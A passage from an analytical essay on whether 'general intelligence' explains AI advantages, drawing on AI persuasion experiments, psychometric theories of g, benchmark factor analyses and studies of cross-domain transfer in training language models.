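| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence, compared with instructions simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
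| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers assigned models and instructions at random, so these are effects on the participants, not just correlations. The effect of scale is less certain, because the larger and smaller models did not all come from the same family and differed in more than size. When a second model chose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That was at least as large as the effect of the older GPT-4o, a far larger model, though few people would say the small model had become as intelligent.

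The team also counted checkable factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. But the team didn't set the number of claims directly, and telling a model to use evidence may also change its tone or the relevance of its arguments. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to provide information and 78% under other instructions.

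Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

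The team then changed one side at a time. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This produced no statistically significant improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team next held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

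This is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write in the time available. It doesn't show whether the length of the messages, the delay before them or the number of factual claims mattered, because the limit changed all three. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but it can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five, yet the coached debaters tied with a slowed AI that made more than twice as many.

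Calling the AI "more intelligent" adds very little to this account as an explanation of why it beat the debaters. The slowed AI used the same kinds of models with the same knowledge, and it had no lead. Even if we stretch "intelligence" to include writing speed, "it can write five times as much, almost instantly" is the more useful explanation, because it predicts that the lead will shrink wherever both sides must be brief.

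Writing speed explains why the AI beat a champion, but probably not why the slowed AI did about as well as coached champions. A program that wrote 294 words of nonsense in under a second would persuade nobody. Something other than speed must account for the slowed AI's performance, perhaps its knowledge or its skill at choosing arguments, and "intelligence" might be a reasonable name for part of it.

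In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation on another topic. The researchers did not run a slowed version of this test, so the AI's lead in donations may have a different cause. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

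### Whether general intelligence has a compact core

These accounts explain advantages in Go, chess and persuasion separately. An AGI's advantage across most contests might come from a different mechanism in each, or from one mechanism in all of them. Sotala describes this as the question of whether the core of general intelligence could be captured in a compact theory, like relativity, or is more like a "swiss army knife" of special tricks.

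The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for a compact core in *Foom & Doom* (2025). His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he thinks runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that AI developers have yet to discover. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people have used them to invent science and industry without examples to copy. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for each of these tasks separately. Byrnes therefore expects that developers who found a similar algorithm could go from unimpressive systems to superhuman ones with little further research.

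Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, had expressed the opposite suspicion in *Realism about rationality* (2018). The title refers to a mindset that finds it natural to expect a simple, powerful theory of intelligence, and Ngo doubted that such a theory exists. He did not count idealised methods that rely on unlimited computation, for the same reason that physics is not a simple description of biology. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for both a planet and a tennis ball. Fitness also has a general definition, but what makes a moth fit has almost nothing in common with what makes a cactus fit, and either may lose its advantage if the environment changes.

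Sotala's and Bostrom's lists of machine advantages both give Ngo some support. Sotala notes that psychologists have proposed that humans have specialised mental modules for tasks such as recognising faces, detecting cheats and handling numbers, and argues that specialised methods are far more effective than general ones. Bostrom suggests that an AI with built-in support for engineering or business strategy would have a big advantage over minds that must use "clunky general-purpose cognition". If so, an AI might beat humans at many tasks partly because it uses less general methods for each.

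Byrnes gives a good reply, that people learn engineering without an engineering module. But his evidence shows only that some learning system can acquire a wide range of skills. It doesn't show that the system is simple, or how much those skills depend on knowledge inherited from earlier generations.

The two views are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because a simple learning algorithm can produce a system full of specialized tricks. AlphaGo Zero's training goal fits on one line, but such training can produce something much messier, as Leela's network illustrates. Cruz found that different components of the network mattered for different patterns of captures, and that some behaved differently when checkmate was near. Byrnes's case is mainly about the learning algorithm, while much of what makes a trained system win is what it has learned.

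Whether an AI's advantage comes from its learning algorithm or from the skills it has acquired affects what "general intelligence" could explain. If one algorithm acquires all of a system's skills, improving it should help in every domain. The algorithm's ability to learn would be close to intelligence in Chollet's sense of efficient learning. But once the skills exist, improving one may do nothing for the others.

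### Whether the summary evaporates

The LessWrong commenter who wrote that the summary "evaporates" was criticising people who treat "being smarter" as a basic property rather than as "a summary for having nailed down many details in ...".

For someone who has to build or repair a system, the details largely replace the term "general intelligence". To recover the lost chess moves, Sandmann and colleagues had to find the network's preference for safe play and counteract it. Trying to make the network "more intelligent" in general would not have worked. The persuasion experiments also gave a more useful answer than the term did.

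The summary is more useful for predicting who will win. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points above that of AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had learned partly from human games. Elo's formula converts that gap into an expected score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 games out of 100. Nobody could have made that forecast by reading the millions of numbers inside the two networks. Ratings also put programs with different designs on one scale. A summary that covers many mechanisms can still be informative, as the temperature was in explaining why the flask cracked.

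The proposed components of an AI's advantage are not interchangeable, unlike the molecules in the flask. More copies help with work that can be divided up, while faster thinking helps with work that must proceed step by step. If "intelligence" covers both, it resembles total cholesterol, which combines components with different effects, more than it resembles horsepower.

Bostrom's answer, which the reading-group guide also summarises, is that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do now, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For example, a large group of copies could design a faster mind. If he is right, the differences between the mechanisms could decide a short contest but would matter less in a longer one.

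## General intelligence in humans as a common cause or an index

Alexander and Kruel both relied on human examples when they argued over whether one property explains success at many tasks. Psychologists have studied the question more systematically since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

The positive manifold is the finding that scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed ten tests that 1,091 Scots took at about the age of 70. All 45 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.39. They ranged from 0.16, between memory for word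 pairs and memory for sequences of positions, to 0.62, between two tests of working quickly with symbols.

Spearman attributed these correlations to a general factor, *g*, the single statistical dimension that captures most of what many test scores share. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence test scores.

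In the simplest model, a person's score on each test is their *g* multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Among people with the same *g*, the two scores would not correlate. In that statistical sense, *g* explains the correlation. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that a psychological explanation must also identify something that goes on in people's minds.

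If *g* produces the test scores, humans already have the kind of property that Alexander expected to give an AI its advantage. But *g* may only summarize the scores, in which case saying that a woman did well on every test because of her high *g* is like saying that share prices rose because the share index did.

### Thermometers and share indexes

A common cause is one underlying property that produces the scores on many tests and so makes them correlate. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare it to the temperature measured by several mediocre thermometers. If someone carries the thermometers from place to place, their readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all. An index is a number computed from many scores, as the Dow Jones is computed from share prices, and it doesn't cause those scores.

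If *g* is a common cause, psychologists can replace the vocabulary test with a different one and still measure *g*, just as anyone can replace one thermometer with another and still measure temperature. But if *g* is an index, changing the tests changes what it measures, and the best set of tests is the one that best predicts whatever the tester cares about. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, suggest that such an index might even include the number of books a person owns. They also think that if *g* is an index, looking for a gene or a brain area for it would be as fruitless as looking for the part of the body that contains health. On this view, Boring's notorious definition of intelligence as what the tests measure is correct.

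The models also imply different effects of interventions. If *g* is a common cause, raising it should raise every test score in proportion to the test's loading, just as warming a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it. Holding a match to one thermometer leaves the other readings unchanged. Raising an index, by contrast, requires changing the things that go into it.

Correlations alone can't show which model is right. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from several measurements because they can't observe it directly. They often take a good statistical fit as evidence that the variable exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a 1978 demonstration that counted people's coin tosses as their answers to test questions. The answers perfectly fitted a standard model that attributes test performance to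 one underlying ability.

### Correlations without a common cause

In 2006, van der Maas and several co-authors proposed an alternative called mutualism, in which abilities correlate because they help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. They adapted their equation from ecological models of species that benefit each other:

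dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over all the other abilities j

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives

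xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

With only two abilities that help each other equally, this becomes x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Solving these gives x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) / (1 − M²), and x₂ is the same with the limits K₁ and K₂ swapped.

Suppose M is 0.5. A child whose limits are both 6 ends up at 12 in both abilities. A second child, whose limits are 12 and 6, ends up at 20 and 16. The second child is better at both abilities, although the children differ in only one limit.

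In a large population where the two limits are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is 2M / (1 + M²), which is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Yet the model contains nothing like *g*, because each limit belongs to one ability and affects the other only through that ability.

An M of 0.5 is very high, since practising one skill usually does little for others. But many weak links add up. With M at 0.07, two abilities would correlate at only 0.14. If ten abilities all help one another to that degree, each pair correlates at about 0.42, close to the average among the ten Scottish tests. When all the links are equally strong, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a common-cause model with equal loadings.

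Godfrey Thomson had proposed another alternative in 1916, now called sampling theory. He thought that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests share some of them. If there were 100 independent and equally important processes, and each test used 50 at random, two tests would typically share 25, half of what each uses, so their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. Kovacs and Conway have developed a modern version called process overlap theory, in which very different tests all draw on a few general processes, such as the control of attention, as well as on processes specific to words or shapes.

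All these theories have critics. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to sampling theory because some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should draw on few processes. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards also often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to have a lot in common. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism because *g* seems to be stable from the age of three, whereas abilities that help each other should become more closely correlated as children grow. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, by Deary, Cox and Ritchie, describes process overlap theory as one more in a century of attempts to "vanquish *g*".

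But that century has not produced an agreed account of what *g* is. Spearman speculated that it was a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested brain size, speed or working memory. Jensen came to identify intelligence with the frequency of brainwaves, but according to Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, that theory did not hold up in brain imaging studies. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) proposes two general factors, one an index and the other a cause. The positive manifold is therefore compatible with a common cause but does not require one.

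### Differences between people and processes inside them

Even if *g* causes differences between people, it may not operate within any one person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden imagine Albert Einstein taking an IQ test on which he has to give the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, holds the numbers in working memory and tries a few rules. Then he notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and he writes down 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight as steps, but not intelligence.

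That omission alone proves little, because speed isn't one of a cheetah's strides and still explains why the cheetah wins a race. Their better argument is about what would happen if someone changed Einstein himself. Height has the same effect whether it varies between people or within one person: in platform shoes, Einstein can reach the same library shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. Perhaps Einstein would have failed the test with a fruit fly's intelligence, but we know this only from comparing humans with fruit flies, not from changing one person's intelligence.

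People with the same score may also differ in how they reach it. In another of Borsboom and colleagues' examples, two equally intelligent relatives get the same question wrong, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't imagine rotating a shape. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his co-workers simulated an extreme case in which each person had their own mental structure, so that one person's scores varied along a single dimension, another's along two, and so on. A model with only one or two dimensions still fitted the population very well. Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, think the standard classification of human abilities, which comes from comparing people, probably doesn't hold within most individuals.

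In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a variable can't be a cause in a population without being a cause for at least some of its members. Anyone who says that differences in *g* cause differences in test scores must therefore accept that, for at least some people, changing their intelligence would change their scores.

In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) replied that there are two ways to change John's *g*. Psychologists usually put *g* on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1 means that John is ahead of 84% of the population. An intervention could bring him down to 0 by making him worse at thinking, or by leaving him alone and raising everyone else's average by one standard deviation. Borsboom compared this to the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali would not have received the yellow jersey if he had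 finished second, and that could have happened because someone else cycled faster. Borsboom did not find this way of reading the model "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and argued only that it is logically possible.

Weinberger's argument seems stronger for test answers, since John would get as many questions right in a cleverer population. Borsboom's reply is more useful for contests, where the outcome depends on rank. Like Nibali's lead, an AI's advantage over humans is relative and would shrink if the humans improved. "It won because it was more intelligent than its opponents" could therefore be a good explanation of who won, even if engineers couldn't use it to predict what would happen if they altered the system.

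### What schooling changes

Schooling is the best-studied way of changing people's test scores. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Researchers compared young men from districts that had made the change with those from districts that hadn't, and estimated that each extra year added an average of 3.7 IQ points. If schooling does this by raising a common cause, scores on all kinds of tests should go up.

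Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested this with their Scottish participants, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, when they were about 11. They compared three models of how schooling might have affected scores on the ten tests at 70, allowing for each person's score at 11. In the first, schooling acted only through *g*. In the second, it acted through *g* and also directly on two tests. In the third, it acted directly on particular tests and had no effect on *g*.

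All three models fitted the data well, but the third fitted best. More schooling went with better scores on seven of the tests, especially a test of memory for stories, but had no significant direct link with the other three, which involved remembering positions, repeating digits backwards and reordering letters and numbers. The third model was clearly better on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, by 9.9 points over the second model and 19.1 over the first.

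Caution is also needed because these people were not randomly assigned to stay at school, and adjusting for one test at age 11 may not remove every difference between those who stayed and those who left. Most had also left school more than 50 years before the later tests, so Ritchie and colleagues could not rule out a general benefit that had faded with age.

*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains that the meaning of the result depends on what *g* is. If *g* is a common cause, schooling apparently does not act on it. If *g* emerges from narrower abilities, the result is expected, because schooling could only have acted on those abilities. But the result doesn't fit mutualism perfectly either. In the example with two children, raising one ability's limit from 6 to 12 also raised the other ability by 4 points. The benefits of schooling should have spread in the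 same way, but three tests showed no sign of it. Perhaps the links between abilities are too weak for the effect to show up, or matter mainly in early childhood.

Whether general intelligence in humans is a common cause or an index, an IQ score is somewhat like total cholesterol, where the same total can reflect different mixes of components. Ten extra points from schooling don't necessarily bring the same abilities as a ten-point difference between two people with the same schooling.

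### What brain damage changes

If abilities depended heavily on each other, a brain injury that destroyed one should also impair the others. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, reviewed injuries confined to one area of the brain and concluded that such injuries cause local deficits rather than a general decline. They count this against mutualism and in favour of two other kinds of model, one that combines *g* with separate specific abilities and one based on Thomson's sampling theory. A supporter of mutualism could answer that its equation describes how abilities grow, and that abilities might need each other while they develop but not afterwards.

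Some brain injuries do have wider effects, depending on where they are. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues examined 80 patients and found that damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not. *Multivariate Lesion Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability* (2020), which covers 402 patients, reports that the location of the damage also predicted *g* in a new sample, with a correlation of 0.42 between predicted and actual scores.

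Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Disconnected*, studied 473 patients and statistically separated *g* from specific abilities. Low *g* was associated with damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere and the connections between them. They describe two patients who both appeared to have poor visuospatial ability (skill at handling shapes and positions), but for different reasons. One had an injury in a part of the right hemisphere linked to that skill. The other had an injury in a left-hemisphere area linked to *g*, and this patient's visuospatial ability no longer looked low once the researchers accounted for *g*.

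This is the best evidence here that something broader than a single skill can affect performance on many tests, but it doesn't show that differences in *g* among healthy people have a single cause. Damage to something that many tests rely on could lower scores on all of them, even if it isn't what makes some healthy people score higher than others. The damaged areas might also be places where many separate processes meet, as sampling theory would predict.

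Working memory is the most popular candidate for the common cause, and among the 402 patients it was statistically indistinguishable from *g*. Curry reports that in wider research it correlates with fluid intelligence at 0.6 to 0.8, but with *g* as a whole at only 0.3 to 0.6. Curry also doubts that calling working memory "intelligence" would help anyone understand it. Psychologists can already measure how much a person holds in working memory without comparing that person with anyone else, whereas *g* is by definition a comparison between people.

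### Curry's bridge

Curry accepts most of the case for mutualism but thinks van der Maas and his co-authors were wrong to conclude that *g* explains nothing. Curry holds that, in everyday speech, intelligent people are better than others at solving the intellectual problems the speaker thinks worth solving. Different cultures value different problems, so *g* is a poor measure of intelligence in this sense. It is also a poor measure of what happens in the brain, since it leaves out nearly all the details.

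Curry argues that *g* is a good model of the relationship between everyday intelligence and a network of mental processes. It picks out the part of everyday intelligence that depends on how well the network works, and the part of the network's functioning that people care about. This would explain why calling someone clever is a useful guide to how they will do at school or work. Employers reward people for getting things done rather than for having a good working memory, and *g* reflects the mental processes that help people do what their society values.

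This is a plausible account of why *g* predicts success, but it gives *g* a smaller role than a common cause would have. It explains why the word "intelligent" is as useful as it is, but holds that the mental processes are what solve the problems. It also depends on a stable relationship between those processes and the tasks people value. That relationship could be very different in an AI, which may have none of the same processes.

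### Alexander on strength

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander answered the charge that people who worry about an intelligence explosion must believe in some pure essence of intelligence. He argued that "intelligence", like "strength", is a bundle of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, squeezing a grip meter and so on. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so one word can cover them all.

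Alexander thinks there may be no answer to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, or to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. He would agree that people should stop talking about strength if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights.

His evidence that intelligence passes this test is that verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of students, the one with the higher verbal score also has the higher mathematics score about 76% of the time. For the two hands, the figure is about 77%.

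That comparison answers the objection that intelligence is too loose an idea to be worth a name. But both halves of the SAT are timed written tests of school subjects, so the correlation of 0.72 is little evidence of how exam results relate to success in war or business. Alexander's other example, Kasparov's score of 135 on an IQ test, is more mixed. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to be surprised that someone chosen only for skill at chess is in the top 1%, and equally reasonable to be surprised that the best player in the world scored no higher.

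Correlations among abilities also do not establish that they have a single common cause. Alexander lists several reasons why different kinds of strength go together, including youth, testosterone and an interest in body-building, and several more for intelligence, such as schooling, nutrition and brain size. So "Tyson won the arm-wrestling match because he is strong" is a good explanation mainly because strong people usually have strong arms. It would be the wrong explanation if the winner were a cyclist with enormous legs and ordinary arms, however high his total score for strength. If intelligence is an index, it explains a victory only when the abilities that raise the index are the ones the contest requires.

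Alexander believes that minds have more in common than that. He thinks animal brains and AI systems are both large networks that learn, and that a bigger network with a better design and more training data will do better at a very wide range of tasks. He credits this idea for the success of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which made its models larger while its rivals were trying to build in expert knowledge of language or vision. Developers can also change a model's size and training data to test whether its abilities rise together, an experiment that psychologists can't run on people.

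## General capability in AI systems, and on one scale with humans

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, as people do. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. However, some comparisons may involve as few as five models.

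Epoch AI also sums up each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that the score of a model m on a benchmark b follows the formula

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. This is the Elo formula in another form, with benchmarks as the opponents. If α_b is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by giving 130 points to Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

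One number per model fits the scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a further check using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured about half of the variation. All the weights were positive, and the largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest problems in FrontierMath. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the scores look slightly more alike than they are.

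Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor, so any two benchmarks should correlate at about 0.58 or more if they share nothing else.

In 2024, David Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac reported a general factor in the scores of 591 AI models on 12 benchmarks, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they saw little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

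These shares are mostly higher than the 40 to 60% typical of *g* in humans, but this doesn't mean that AI models have more general minds, because the share depends on who or what is tested. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 18 together, almost every ability would correlate with every other, because nearly all of them improve with age. Samples of AI models often have a similarly wide range of ability. Epoch AI points out that results on one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, from 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and models so far apart would rank the same way on almost any test.

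A language model's size may play the same role as age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a public leaderboard of language models and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores was apparently a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several narrower capabilities, which in turn produce the scores. This statistical model fitted better than the usual factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

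Kearns regards the factor's link with model size as a defect, but the link is useful for finding causes. Developers can change a model's size, and if doing so changes most of its scores, size is a common cause of them. But size is a fact about a model's parts, and few people who say an AI would win because it is intelligent mean that it has more parameters.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce such scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. General capability would be a common cause of the scores in the deep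 world, but only a summary of separate abilities in the contingent one.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a model has one general capability or several separate ones. Suppose a developer has separate teams for mathematics, coding and vision, and each team adds 20 points a year to the model's score in its subject. Over three years the scores go from 20 to 40 to 60 in all three subjects. They correlate perfectly, although no team's work has helped another's.

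Even the contingent world has a common cause, but that cause is the developer's money and effort, which lie outside the model. This matters for the claim about AGI because, in the deep world, a model with high general capability should also do well in a contest that nobody prepared it for, whereas in the contingent world it should do well only in the kinds of contest its developer has paid for.

AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of text from the web, but they soon overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

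Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. This component gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks with many steps, and its 2024 and 2025 models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

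The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the second component was barely larger than random data would produce. A better test would use a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and check whether scores on it still correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

Benchmark makers have seldom had to decide whether a general ability causes high scores or is only a name for them. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, contrasts them with psychologists, who increasingly treat test answers as the effects of an ability and try to rule out other causes. Benchmark makers apparently treat their questions as a sample of everything the ability covers, which is why benchmarks are so long. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge,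 has 15,908 questions. But a skill such as mathematical reasoning can be used in endlessly many situations, so no list of questions is certain to represent it. A high score also doesn't establish that one ability produced it.

### Whether the general factor is breaking up

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that general capability is giving way to specialisation. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, with 42% of the scores available. He divided the models into four periods and used the same four benchmarks to calculate how much of the variance the first component captured in each period.

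| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests a second dimension has appeared, separating tests that reward deep search from tests that reward wide recall.

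Four models are far too few to support this, and Krakauer says the sample can't confirm it statistically. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the benchmarks were unrelated. When Krakauer pooled models from all the periods, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When every new model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, and the correlations shrink. Similarly, height strongly affects who becomes a professional basketball player, but it may be a poor predictor of who is best among the professionals.

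Krakauer's best result comes from controlling for release date. He used it to predict each model's score, then analyzed only how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. On five benchmarks and 19 models, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive. So the tendency of newer models to score higher doesn't fully explain general capability. Models released at the same time still differ in size, however, so this result doesn't rule out Kearns's explanation.

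Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign that specialised abilities lie beneath general capability, but the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so subtracting the factor is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another, and with five tests the correlations will average about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

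The pairs that stayed positively correlated were competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53). But when Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science dropped from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. A fixed division between two abilities should have produced a more stable correlation.

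### Training in one domain and testing in others

Psychologists had to rely on schooling reforms and brain injuries to see what happens when one ability changes, but AI researchers can train a model in one domain and test it in the others. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Skills often carry over from one kind of task to another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles improved models' results in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%, although the training included neither subject. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the models remained poor at the games. *OpenVisTool* (2026) reports that a model trained only to navigate screens of buttons and menus gained 14.1 points at searching for details in pictures. The researchers think it had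 learned general techniques, such as cropping an image to the part that matters. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports a similar result and attributes it partly to demands that the two kinds of work share.

Practice at one task helps most with similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that learned to bargain in one of two simulated markets. Practice in either market raised its score in the other, from 0.318 to 0.502 in the first and from 0.174 to 0.491 in the second. But practice at arranging calendars cut its score in one of the markets by about half.

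Such losses are common. In the *OpenVisTool* experiments, training on picture search alone lowered the model's score at turning images of web pages into code from 42.0 to 21.6. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual puzzles and games, suggests that this happens because a model can learn a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another. Training on broad sets of tasks carried over best, while training on geometry carried over least and sometimes did harm.

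Whether improving one ability improves others also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models that had improved at mathematics in two ways. Models trained by reinforcement learning often improved at other tasks too, while models trained to imitate worked examples often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. General capability resembles total cholesterol in this respect, because getting better at mathematics has no single effect on a model's other abilities.

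Some of the gains may come from ability the models already had. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other domains, but they improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly after training on those tasks. The researchers' explanation is that the models had already absorbed a great deal of mathematics, code and science from their original training text, and almost any further training brought it out.

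*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares the directions in which training on different domains would adjust a model's parameters, taking the domains in pairs. A value of 1 would mean that two domains call for the same adjustments, 0 that the adjustments are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. Nearly all the values lay between −0.15 and 0.15. The adjustments for questions about tables also helped with simulation, science and logic, while those for mathematics and coding worked slightly against almost every other domain.

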